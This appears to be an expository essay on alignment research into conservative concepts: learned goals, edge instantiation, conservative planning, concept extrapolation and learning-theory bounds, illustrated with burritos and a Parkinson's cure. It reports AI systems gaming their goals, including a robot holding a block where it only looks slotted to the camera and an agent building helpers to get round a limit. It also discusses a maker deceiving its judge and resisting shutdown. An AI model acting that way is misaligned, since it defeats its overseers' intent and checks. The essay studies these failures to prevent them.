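# Whether a conservatively learned goal can still permit useful novel solutions

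## Asking for something new with a goal learned from examples

People can give a machine a goal by writing it out as a formula or a list of conditions, or by showing the machine examples and having it infer the goal. Examples suit goals that nobody knows how to write out. Few people could define a screwdriver precisely, for instance, but almost anyone can sort screwdrivers from other tools. A program that learns from such sorted examples is a classifier. It takes in a description of a new object and returns a yes or a no, usually with a degree of confidence. If a second program searches for objects that the classifier accepts, and builds them, the classifier serves as a goal.

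Goals learned from examples tend to accept things their designers never had in mind. As one remedy, researchers have proposed teaching the system a *conservative concept*, a learned category that is simple but accepts little beyond what resembles its positive examples. The drawback is that this may also rule out novel solutions, meaning results or plans unlike every training example in at least one stated respect. Much of the appeal of a powerful system lies in finding such solutions, for example a new medicine, which is by definition unlike the old ones.

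### How a learned goal goes wrong

The first problem is that the same set of labels can fit more than one category. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticises Bill Hibbard's suggestion to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then make that recogniser the basic drive of more intelligent machines. Suppose the training set marks three photographs of smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine later encounters a smiley face the size of a molecule. One category that fits every label includes the molecular face and another excludes it, so the labels alone give no way to choose between them.

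Even a small black-and-white image, 256 pixels on a side, has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into yes and no. The learner chooses among the divisions that fit its data according to its *inductive bias*, a built-in preference that usually favours simple categories. Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognisers would outperform people and would not mistake molecular smileys for human smiles. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to tell the two apart but hard to know how the person who supplied the labels would classify the smileys, because that depends on wishes the labels only partly reveal.

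Strong search adds a second problem to ambiguity. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that such a search lands on an extreme member of the category rather than a random one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the general reason by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that when an objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe a situation, an optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, if each smile takes a quantity s of material and the stock is M, the system can make M/s smiles. The learned category doesn't refer to size, so the system makes the most smiles by using the smallest s that still passes.

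Forbidding one extreme solution tends to produce another. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds helpers that move the rest. When they give the maximum score for four buckets and nothing extra for more, the agent still has helpers refill the cauldron, because that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

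A small version of these thought experiments has occurred in a laboratory. A commenter on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, relayed an account from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Researchers trained a robot to recognise success, probably a block sitting in a slot, and then to bring about whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked slotted in the camera images. As the commenter remembered it, adding data on the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem.

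### Between the simplest category and the smallest

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the remedy with whole numbers. Suppose a person with a category in mind answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little else in common with 3 or 19. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. "Primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still and slightly more complex. The narrowest category, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", fits all seven answers merely by memorising them. The middle two categories are conservative concepts, since they exclude 9^999 but still include 7, 11 and 17, which the learner hasn't been shown.

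In their research proposal, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, Taylor and colleagues illustrate the same scale with screwdrivers. They imagine a system that is given detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may well include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which may be cheaper and easier to produce than ordinary ones. The narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it is unable to make a screwdriver. The designers wanted "a pretty average screwdriver", which requires a concept somewhere between these two.

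None of the obvious techniques achieved this in 2016. An ordinary classifier performs well only if the negative examples in training resemble the ones it will meet later, but a search for the highest-scoring object leads straight to odd cases that the training set hardly covers. Adding correctly labeled odd cases has limited benefit, because people find them hard to judge and the retrained models have new odd cases of their own. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from someone's behavior, has the same weakness because it also learns a simple separation by default. Generative adversarial training uses one model to make objects and a second to distinguish them from the real examples. Its risk is being too strict, since the second model may detect differences far finer than any the first can control. If the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the original handles, the second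 model will reject every screwdriver the first one makes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest some research directions, such as isolating the important features of the examples and matching new objects on those alone, or accepting only unambiguously positive cases. But they are not sure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in the world, as *gold* does, rather than one drawn for convenience. If there is no natural stopping place between the simplest category and the smallest, designers have to choose how narrow to make the category for each goal, and they cannot tell from the examples when they have chosen badly.

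### The sixth burrito

In Arbital's burrito problem, a system sees five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples, then must make a sixth burrito for a person to eat. The new burrito has to differ from the first five, because the task is not to copy one molecule for molecule, and it must not be poisonous. Designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the system might then avoid botulinum and not ricin, and adding a ricin example would still leave radioactive iodine-131. The hope behind conservatism is that a narrow category around the positive examples, none of which contains poison, will exclude even poisons the designers never thought of. The category has to cover burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a safe burrito and a deadly one can look identical to a camera.

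Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 proposal, had already tried to make this precise in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015). Her method starts from a *base distribution*, the probabilities with which a trusted source would produce each option (here, the usual range of burritos), and measures how far a new way of making burritos departs from it. A small departure limits the expected harm. But she noted that every new method makes burritos that the earlier methods were unlikely to make, so a system allowed only small departures "could very well end up paralyzed", and she had no clear rule for telling safe departures from unsafe ones. Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) adds a case, which he admits is contrived, in which cosmic rays have raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain. Every training burrito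 is then slightly radioactive, so the learner treats radioactivity as part of what makes something a burrito and classifies a burrito made from clean ingredients as unnatural.

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher commenting on Arbital, doubted that conservatism needs separate work. He thought the problem ran two situations together. In one, the designers hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they would wish, and he felt hopeless about that. In the other, a burrito is whatever a checking process that people can actually run would approve, given enough time. A learner rewarded by that process could earn its reward by making things that are definitely burritos, so if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, ordinary training should supply the caution. Yudkowsky was less sure that ordinary training would stop in the right place. In the exchange that begins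 *To me, the most natural way*, he gave the example of a system trained with fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative. If it maximises the learned category, it might remove every trace of staleness and then continue in the same direction, past anything a person would recognise as fresh. Christiano's argument seems sound where a good checking process exists, but such a process is much harder to imagine for a drug whose harm takes twenty years to appear than for a burrito.

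### A cure that nobody has seen

The 2016 proposal opens with a task of this harder sort. A team wants an advanced system to generate plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. They might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search broadly through possible remedies, but not one to multiply robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly and efficiently while badly damaging the biosphere.

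Taylor and colleagues do not return to this task when they discuss conservative concepts, and it fits the screwdriver pattern badly. Nobody can show a system 10,000 cures for Parkinson's disease, because medicine can treat the symptoms but has no cure. The designers would have to use stand-ins, such as drugs that cure other diseases or treatments that ease this one. A concept that fits tightly around existing treatments would include one more drug that steadies a tremor. It could well exclude a remedy that works by a new mechanism, which may be the only kind that cures the disease. Loosening the concept enough to include that remedy also loosens it in other directions. The proposal acknowledges that the skill that lets a system find unexpected solutions also lets it find loopholes, which meet the stated goal but not the intended one.

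The case looks less bleak if the examples show only the result the designers want, not the steps that bring it about. A patient who has permanently recovered resembles millions of healthy people, whatever the drug was. But the plan with the robotic laboratories could also end in recovered patients. This is one reason to want conservative plans, whose steps resemble steps already seen or approved, as well as conservative concepts.

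### False acceptance and false rejection

A learned concept can make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. *False acceptance* is counting as a success something the designers would reject, such as the molecular smile or the burrito with ricin in it. *False rejection* is refusing something they would have welcomed, such as the burrito from clean ingredients or the unfamiliar cure. If G is everything the designers would welcome and A is everything the concept accepts, the false acceptances are the members of A outside G, and the false rejections are the members of G outside A. Shrinking A without changing anything else cannot create a false acceptance, because it adds nothing to A, and it cannot remove an existing false rejection.

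In the number example, suppose the person had the odd primes in mind all along. We can then check each category on the whole numbers from 1 to 30 and count the results.

| Category | Numbers accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 | 6 (1, 9, 15, 21, 25, 27) | 0 |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 2 (9, 15) | 2 (23, 29) |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 0 | 2 (23, 29) |
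| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 | 5 (7, 11, 17, 23, 29) |

From top to bottom, false acceptances fall from six to zero and rejections of good numbers rise from zero to five. Moving from odd numbers to primes within the same range removes two false acceptances without losing any good numbers, while narrowing the primes to the bare list loses three good numbers and removes no false acceptances. Tightening does harm only where it excludes something good, and the designers of a real system do not know in advance where that is.

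Weighting the errors differently doesn't help either. A reader of Arbital's page suggested training a classifier with a penalty a hundred times larger for a false acceptance than for a false rejection, plus a penalty for complexity. This changes nothing on the seven labelled numbers, because all four categories classify them without error and the complexity penalty still favours "all odd numbers". A conservative learner needs some penalty for accepting cases where it has no labels. Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2015) does something close to this by rejecting any case that is much more probable in deployment than it was in training.

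The condition that nothing else changes matters. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies an employer who publishes a cutoff score for a job without knowing exactly what score marks a qualified person. If the cutoff is too low, people improve enough to meet it but are still unqualified. If it is somewhat too high, qualified candidates improve until they meet it, and the employer neither accepts unqualified people nor rejects qualified ones. The result depends on every good candidate being able to meet the stricter cutoff. A chemist can sometimes rework a promising molecule until it resembles approved drugs, but a cure that works only because it is unlike them would stop working if it were changed this way.

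Anyone who wants a cure from a cautious system therefore faces three questions. The first is whether designers can require a familiar result but leave the means open, so that a strange drug is acceptable as long as it produces ordinary health. The second is how tight the boundary must be, since the examples do not determine it and a strong search may find any harmful case the boundary still allows. The third is whether safety requires giving up some generalization, or whether designers can exclude the bad cases and keep the good ones, as the step from odd numbers to primes did.

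## Thought experiments on familiar results and unfamiliar means

A result is the state of the world that a goal describes, and the means are the actions and intermediate steps that bring it about. Designers can require the result, the means, both or neither to be familiar. Whether a cautious system could deliver a new cure depends a good deal on this choice.

### Four combinations

A burrito cooked in a kitchen is a familiar result produced by familiar means. If a nanofactory (an imagined machine that assembles objects molecule by molecule) made the same burrito, the result would still be familiar but the means would be new. When a company finds a new drug by screening compounds and running ordinary clinical trials, the result is new but the means are familiar. If engineers grew a new type of engine in a vat, both the result and the means would be unfamiliar.

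A conservative concept restricts only the result and conservative planning restricts only the means, so they let different things through.

| Example | Result | Means | Conservative concept | Conservative planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked burrito | familiar | familiar | accepts | accepts |
| Burrito from a nanofactory | familiar | new | accepts | rejects |
| New drug from ordinary trials | new | familiar | rejects | accepts |
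| New machine from a new process | new | new | rejects | rejects |

A system restricted to familiar results and familiar means can make burritos by cooking them, but little else. If designers drop only the restriction on means, it can also make a burrito with a nanofactory. If they drop only the restriction on results, it can also make the new drug. It can make the new machine only if they drop both restrictions.

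Whether a new drug counts as an unfamiliar result depends on what we treat as the result. To a chemist, the drug is the result and the trials are the means, but to a patient, the drug is one of the means and the result is health. On the patient's view, the discovery is a new way to reach a familiar result, so a conservative concept that excludes it on the chemist's view now includes it.

### One cure at three levels of description

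People with Parkinson's disease lose about 80% of the dopamine-producing cells in a brain area that controls muscle movement, according to *How artificial intelligence could unlock Parkinson greatest mysteries*, an article from UHN, a Canadian hospital network. Suppose a system finds a molecule that brings those cells back. The cured patient would resemble millions of healthy people, even though the molecule would be unlike any known one and the world as a whole would be in a state it has never been in before.

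Let s be the complete state of the world after treatment, and let φ(s) be a description that keeps only some features of s. A concept is a set A of acceptable descriptions, and the system counts s as a success when φ(s) is in A. The cure can fall inside a narrow A if φ records the patient's health, but it falls outside if φ records the structure of the molecule. If φ records everything, every possible future falls outside A, including one in which the system does nothing.

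Designers therefore have to leave something out, and they can't learn from the examples what to leave out. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, host Daniel Filan pointed out that almost every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than it has ever been. A learner could in principle treat each new length as a reason to reverse its goal. Armstrong replied that a learner should ignore such changes unless evidence suggests they matter, but he agreed that people rely on their own judgement to decide which features are relevant.

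At the patient's level, designers can draw a narrow category around healthy movement, memory, mood and so on without ruling out a cure. This is logically sound because shrinking A restricts only the features that φ keeps, and the molecule isn't one of them.

The trouble comes from the other features φ drops. Westover and Westover (2025), in *General AI May Revolutionize Neurology*, imagine a system meant to optimise the well-being of Parkinson's patients. It might increase dopamine therapy aggressively to control their movement symptoms, causing personality changes that make their lives worse overall. They also imagine an intensive-care system that stops seizures by sedating patients too heavily. In the Parkinson's example, a patient with steady hands and an altered personality would pass a category based on movement alone. Adding personality to the description removes this false acceptance,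 in this instance without excluding any new molecule.

Whether φ should include blood chemistry is harder to decide. A narrow burrito concept excludes poisons because the example burritos contain none, but no healthy person has the new molecule in their blood either. If φ includes blood chemistry, the category excludes every patient who still carries the drug, and only a treatment that works and then leaves the body can pass. If φ omits it, a slow poison can also pass, since the patient looks healthy on the day of the check. Designers could instead describe the patient's health over thirty years, which would rule out a slow poison. But the system has to choose the drug before those years have passed, so it must predict the patient's health, and it has the least data for doing so when the molecule is unlike any known drug.

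The choice of examples matters too. Armstrong's *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* mentions an AI super-surgeon that tries to preserve the typical features of its surroundings, and so might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. A system for treating Parkinson's could make a similar mistake if its examples were people on existing treatments. They continue to decline, so a patient who stopped declining would be atypical. If the examples were healthy people, a cured patient would be typical.

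Researchers have already given a machine a goal of roughly this form in the laboratory, at the level of the cell. Gladstone Institutes' *This Is AI Designing Its Own Experiments* describes an AI-driven microscope that has to find out what makes cells with Parkinson's disease behave like healthy ones. It triggers molecular changes in the cells and uses the results to design its next experiment, and the scientists give it no instructions beyond the goal. Gladstone Institutes explain elsewhere that the cells are human neurons derived from a patient with the disease. A neuron that behaves normally in a dish is still a long way from a healthy patient, and the microscope's freedom is easy to tolerate because its actions affect only the dish.

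### Harmful means and steps that last

Two plans can leave patients in the same state of health even if one runs ordinary trials with volunteers and in the other a company tests thousands of molecules on people who never agreed to it. If φ covers only the patients who recover, φ(s) is identical for both plans, and no category over φ can separate them, however narrow it is. A much simpler task has the same problem. In Arbital's example, an AI is asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Besides getting the color right, it must not shoot people who stand between the painter and a car, and it must not use poisonous paint even if that is cheaper.

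Designers can extend the description to cover bystanders, rivers, wages and whatever else they think of. Each addition catches more harm, but it also brings the description closer to covering the whole world. At that point every outcome is unfamiliar, so a narrow concept rejects them all.

Means and results are also harder to separate than they appear in the table, because every step leaves the world in some state and that state may last. A nanofactory still exists after it has made one burrito. In the pink-car example, Yudkowsky worries about nanotechnology that keeps copying itself after painting the cars, and about an abort button that shuts off the AI but leaves its nanomachines running. He suggests that designers look for *abortable* plans, which the system can turn into low-impact plans fairly quickly at any point.

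Steps with lasting effects are at least visible in the final state. Designers could require that nothing unfamiliar remain outside the patients once the task is over, which would rule out the leftover nanofactory. But this would also rule out a new kind of plant for manufacturing the drug, and it might not prevent the secret experiments, since a company could have removed every trace of them by then. Requiring a familiar result is useful, but a system with a wide choice of actions also needs some restriction on the means it uses.

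### Conservative planning and flagged steps

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes conservative planning as such a restriction. Other things being equal, the system chooses a plan whose steps resemble the usual causes of the result, or the elements of plans that people have already approved. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients from a store and cooks them. In another of his examples, the system sees human players run around in a video game and then must plan how a character will move a box to the end of a room. The character can fly, but the conservative plan keeps it on the ground because the players stayed there.

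He wants a backstop for when another safeguard fails, and doesn't mean to cripple the system. Suppose a limit on the system's overall impact has a loophole, and the system plans to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. Some steps, such as taking stars apart for more material, have no precedent, so the system would not carry them out automatically.

Familiar steps don't guarantee a good outcome. A conservative concept of smiling might accept only the smiles of actual humans who are experiencing pleasure. A conservative planner might then produce these smiles by giving people heroin, an existing drug, and by breeding more people through ordinary pregnancy. Both the result and the means are familiar, as with the cooked burrito. Yudkowsky presents this as an improvement on molecular smiley faces but says that nobody could call it a solution.

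Whether conservative planning permits a cure depends on how one describes the steps. Screening compounds, testing them on animals and running a clinical trial all have long precedents, so a conservative planner could discover a new drug that way. But a routine early-stage trial can also be described as "give this molecule to a person", which has no precedent if the molecule is new. Designers who restrict means instead of results must still choose how specifically to describe each step.

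Yudkowsky leaves room for steps without precedent. The system would cook a burrito rather than use nanotechnology if the nanotechnology wasn't especially necessary, and it should ask its users before developing any new technology it does need. He distinguishes a planner that looks for plans with few or no unusual steps from one that makes the plan first and then flags the unusual steps for a person to check before the system acts. If synthesising a burrito with a nanomachine had fewer side effects than any other method, the second planner would present that step to its user instead of discarding the plan.

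He also warns that if people rely on conservatism to stop a very powerful search, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes, and even a narrow concept may contain a few dangerous cases that the search can find. As a possible fix, he considers counting an option as exceptional if it is the *only* conservative option with some special property that the search is targeting. This might catch the dangerous cases, but any event the system plans is special in at least one way, because the system planned it, so a careless version of the rule could flag everything.

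### Could a person judge an unfamiliar step?

Flagging a step helps only if the person checking it can tell a good step from a bad one. Yudkowsky mentions "the standard problems with user checking" without elaborating. A doctor shown a new molecule unlike any known one has no experience to judge it by, and reassurance from the system that proposed it is weak evidence.

Doctors judge a new drug by testing it on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers and then on larger groups, and they can stop after any stage. A person can approve the next small test without knowing whether the drug is safe. The method fails if the first test can do irreversible damage, as with a machine that copies itself, or if the harm appears long after the tests have ended.

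In the burrito exchange, Christiano's (2016) case for ordinary training relied on a judge that people can actually run. He agreed that such a judge seems hard to build if it has to be extremely powerful. The prospects are better if it need only be somewhat more powerful than the system that makes the burritos, because it has to examine only about 1% of them. It could use 50 times as many resources to examine a burrito as the maker used to make it, and still use only half as many overall. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough.

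Spot checks suit a system that makes thousands of burritos and learns from its ratings. Any single step that could do lasting damage needs to be checked before the system takes it. Christiano suggested having the judge evaluate steps in advance and letting it examine the computation that produced them. He still worried that the maker might think of something the judge doesn't, and so deceive a judge that is smarter overall. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

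Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal standard, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof rating machine that would detect poisons unknown to its builders. This worry is serious for a new drug, because unknown toxicity is a central risk with any unstudied molecule. Cautious generalisation would avoid that risk, but only by rejecting the drug unless someone intervened.

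### Extending the concept instead of narrowing it

A few days earlier Christiano had made a suggestion that is more permissive toward unfamiliar things. The system would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, then make whatever is most likely to be a burrito rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose a system asked to cure Parkinson's disease gives a probability of 0.5 to "cured" meaning steady movement, 0.3 to steady movement with an unchanged personality, and 0.2 to both of these plus regrown dopamine cells. A heavy dose of existing drugs that steadies movement but alters personality has a 0.5 chance of counting as a cure. A strange new molecule that achieves all three has a chance of 1, and its strangeness doesn't lower that chance. But a molecule that achieves all three and destroys the liver ten years later also gets a 1, because none of the meanings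 includes liver health.

Yudkowsky allowed that a system imaginative enough to consider many hypotheses might turn out to be conservative in practice, but he didn't find this obvious. The system might learn how people classify burritos and then present them with a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito.

Armstrong thinks that a goal should grow along with the system's understanding of the world. When the features behind a goal stop occurring together, he wants the system to extend the goal to the new situation, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. Physicists did something similar with energy, a concept that changed with relativity but is clearly continuous with the earlier one. Other concepts split into several. The old idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the study of how hot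 and cold feel.

Armstrong's toy example for AI uses pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. The face and the text always agree, so the system has no need to separate them until it gains the ability to change the text. At that point, Armstrong says, it should notice that the two can differ and generate several candidates for what its reward was about. Agents in CoinRun, a simple platform game, show what happens without this step. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agents learned to go right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents ignored it.

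An unfamiliar cure could also split a concept into two interpretations. The healthy people in the examples have both steady movement and working dopamine cells. An implant might restore movement without the cells, and the examples don't settle whether that patient is cured. A narrow concept that requires both features would reject the implant. Armstrong's system would keep both interpretations and could combine them cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one treatment scores 1.0 on one interpretation and 0.3 on the other, while a second treatment scores 0.6 on each. Adding the scores favors the first treatment, by 1.3 to 1.2. Adding their logarithms ranks the treatments as multiplying the scores would, and favors the second, by 0.36 to 0.30. This method penalizes a treatment when the interpretations disagree about it, but not merely for being new.

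In the AXRP interview, Armstrong called this kind of mix "more a placeholder than a full method" and said it doesn't really work when the candidates are direct opposites. It also requires the right interpretation to be among the candidates, as the liver example shows. He can easily construct toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, mainly because there are too many options and a wrong choice does too much harm. He thinks the difficulty of extending human values is a question more for experiments than for theory.

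In Armstrong's research plan, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, an agent would first learn what typically happens in its surroundings, for example that people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. Armstrong expects this to make the agent far too conservative. The next stage would reduce the conservatism while trying to keep as much of the protection against side effects as possible.

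### When the task itself demands novelty

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, two alignment researchers, argued in 2024 that the most valuable tasks, such as curing cancer, require a system to solve new problems in new ways. People can describe success, perhaps as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but they can't list the steps in advance, so the goal has to specify an outcome. Gillen and Barnett express this with a condition on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. If a is the system's early actions, s the later state of the world and g the goal, then I(a; g | s) should be close to zero. Once you know how things turned out, you learn almost nothing more about whether the system reached the goal by finding out what it did. By contrast, a constraint such as "always act kindly" depends on the actions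 and their immediate effects, and hardly at all on the distant outcome.

The obstacles in such a project are varied and hard to foresee, and later steps build on earlier discoveries. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how ions carry nerve signals by putting electrodes into squid nerve fibers, which they could do only because someone had observed that some squid have extremely large fibers. Nobody could have put that experiment on a list of approved steps before the observation. Gillen and Barnett expect a capable system to devise strategies as it meets each obstacle, and to acquire facts and skills that its designers never gave it. They think having people direct this learning would be safer but would slow the work dramatically. They also think simple constraints on behavior tend to be either easy to exploit or so broad that they make the system less useful.

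This is a strong objection to a planner that permits no unusual steps, but it is less decisive against one that flags them for people to review. A committee could examine ten unusual steps a year but not ten thousand a day, and the argument doesn't establish how many a particular cure would need. Gillen and Barnett have in mind projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and they accept that human decisions are workable for some tasks. They also think parts of their case probably contain mistakes.

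The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a possible reply in an essay on how human-like the motivations of a safe AI must be. He agrees that people will want some systems to pursue long-term outcomes, but for safety he puts most weight on motivations that apply to actions. An agent with a rule against lying refuses any action that involves a lie, even if refusing now will cause it to tell five lies later. The rule only excludes options that involve lying, and the agent chooses among the rest on other grounds.

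Carlsmith suspects that an AI's concept can differ more from the human one when the AI uses it to filter options than when it maximises it, because a filter doesn't search for whatever scores highest. He compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with making the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that people wouldn't, but they can still be reliable enough on unfamiliar pictures. Similarly, an AI that cared about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty, might still reject the dangerous options it actually meets. He thinks researchers can study this directly by training a system on one set of options and testing it on another.

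The filter in Carlsmith's essay is meant to exclude rogue behavior such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. It would not exclude a step just for being unfamiliar, so a strange route to a cure could pass. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this makes powerful systems safe, and he calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motivations extremely dangerous. A system with a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its filter happens to allow. The filter also needs the right weight. If it counts for too little, the goal will override it, and if it counts for too much, Carlsmith expects the system to become too averse to breaking the rule to be useful.

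## Proofs about how narrowly a concept can be learned from examples

A filter protects people only if it excludes the bad options, and nothing discussed so far guarantees that a learned filter will. Learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with what an algorithm can provably infer from examples, offers guarantees under assumptions about what the true category might be. Some of its theorems cover learners that judge the cases they meet, while others cover learners that must produce new cases, which is closer to what people want from a machine that designs drugs.

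### The tightest box around the examples

Suppose chemists describe every drug by d numbers, such as its weight, solubility and daily dose, and a drug is safe exactly when each number falls within a certain range. With two numbers, the safe drugs fill a rectangle, and with more they fill a box in d dimensions. The learner doesn't know the ranges and sees only examples of safe drugs. For each number, it accepts any value from the smallest to the largest in those examples, so the drugs it accepts fill the smallest box that contains all the examples.

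The learned box never accepts a drug it should reject. Every example lies within the true range on every feature, so everything between the smallest and largest examples does too, and the learned box sits inside the true one. This matters when a strong search is looking for drugs that the learner accepts, because an ordinary learning guarantee allows a few errors on typical cases, and the search may lead directly to them.

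The learned box can still reject safe drugs near the edges of the true box. Suppose the designers will tolerate missing a share e of the safe drugs, and want the probability of missing more than that to be at most p. Inside each of the true box's 2d faces, we define a strip just thick enough that a new example falls in it with probability e/(2d). If at least one example lands in every strip, the learned box reaches into all of them. Any safe drugs it misses are then within the strips, which together hold at most a share e.

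One example misses a given strip with probability 1 − e/2d. All of m independent examples miss it with probability (1 − e/2d)^m, which is at most exp(−em/2d). Since there are 2d strips, the probability that at least one stays empty is at most 2d·exp(−em/2d). Setting this equal to p and solving for m gives a sufficient number of examples:

m = (2d/e) ln(2d/p)

With e and p both at 0.05, 351 examples are enough for 2 features and about 33,200 are enough for 100 features.

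But e is a share of cases *from the same source as the training examples*. Suppose the only feature is a dose, which is safe anywhere from 0 to 100 milligrams, and every past drug used between 40 and 50. By the formula, 148 examples are enough that the learner will probably reject fewer than 5% of doses like the past ones. It will still certainly reject at least 90% of the safe range, and more examples from the same source won't help someone whose new drug needs 70 milligrams. The bound limits false rejections of familiar cases, but it doesn't limit how many useful novelties the learner rejects.

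The box permits some novel solutions because it treats each feature separately. Two drugs that differ on all 20 features span a box with 2^20 corners, over a million combinations, and the learner has seen only two of them. The box could therefore include a cure that combines familiar properties in a new way, but not one with any unprecedented property.

This freedom is safe only if the safe drugs form a box. Suppose the two features are doses of two ingredients, and a patient can tolerate up to 1 gram in total. The safe combinations then form a triangle. A learner shown 1 gram of the first ingredient alone and 1 gram of the second alone will accept the whole square that contains them, including 1 gram of each, which is twice the safe total. More examples of safe drugs will never reveal the mistake, because they all lie inside the square.

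### When no smallest category exists

The method also depends on there being a smallest box, one that lies inside every other box containing the examples. With other kinds of category, there may be no smallest one that fits the examples. Suppose a category can consist of at most two unbroken ranges of whole numbers, as when a dose works at a low level or a high one, and the examples are 1, 5 and 9. One category that fits is 1 to 5 together with 9. Another is 1 together with 5 to 9. They share only the three examples, and a category containing just those numbers would need three ranges, so no permitted category that fits the examples lies inside both. Whichever category the learner picks may include numbers that don't belong.

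Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, proved the general condition under which a learner that sees only positive examples can choose, from a given family of categories, one that lies wholly inside the true category. It can do this from a manageable number of examples if and only if the family is not too large and is *closed under intersection*, meaning that whenever two of its categories overlap, the overlap is also in the family. To see why closure is necessary, suppose the family lacks the overlap of two of its categories, and all the examples come from that overlap. Either category could be the true one, so the learner must choose a category that lies inside both. No category in the family matches the overlap exactly, so the learner's choice must leave out part of it, however many examples it sees.

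A family that meets the condition can be learned from fairly few examples. If it has 2^k categories, h(k ln 2 + ln h) random examples are enough to bring both the share of the category that the learner misses and the probability of failure down to 1/h. With about a million categories (k = 20), getting both down to 5% takes 338 examples. Natarajan also showed that at most k well-chosen examples identify any category in such a family, so a teacher who knew the category would need at most 20.

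Taylor and colleagues worried that there may be no natural stopping place between the simplest category and the smallest. If designers choose a family of sets that is closed under intersection, the examples determine a stopping place, which is the smallest set in the family that contains them all. The designers still have to use judgement to choose the family. For example, the family of all possible sets is closed under intersection, but its smallest set containing the examples is just the examples themselves, so the learner accepts nothing new.

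### Learning to answer "I don't know"

Part of the difficulty in placing the boundary comes from forcing the learner to answer yes or no. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988), the learner sees positive and negative examples and produces a program that can also answer "I don't know". The program is *reliable* if it answers yes only for members of the category and no only for non-members. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but worthless, so the program must also, with high probability, be *useful*, meaning that it answers "I don't know" for only a small share of cases drawn from the same source as the training examples.

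The method is to keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and answer only when all of them agree. Since the true rule is one of the candidates, a unanimous answer must be correct. To leave at most a fraction e of cases unanswered with K candidates, it is enough for each remaining rule to disagree with the true rule on at most e/K of cases, because the disagreements then add up to at most e. Ensuring this with probability at least 1 − p takes (K/e) ln(K/p) examples, or about 15,200 for 100 candidates with e and p at 0.05. By the same kind of argument, a learner that may pick any remaining rule and be wrong on up to a fraction e of cases needs only about 152.

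Rivest and Sloan illustrate this with the American tax rules on who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the definition into simple parts, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teaches one part per lesson. The finished program might still output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening generations have all died. Rivest and Sloan accept this because the case is so rare. The learner can also identify which part of the definition is causing the doubt and request more teaching on it.

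A new kind of cure, like the great-great-great-granddaughter, hardly ever occurs in the training source, so the guarantee allows the program to answer "I don't know." That answer is much better than a refusal because it flags the case for referral to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can take over the decision.

Full reliability can require an extremely large number of examples. In *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, Kivinen (1995) proved that simple conjunctions (rules that require every feature on some list) cannot be learned reliably and usefully from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. For rectangles in two or more dimensions, no finite number of examples is enough.

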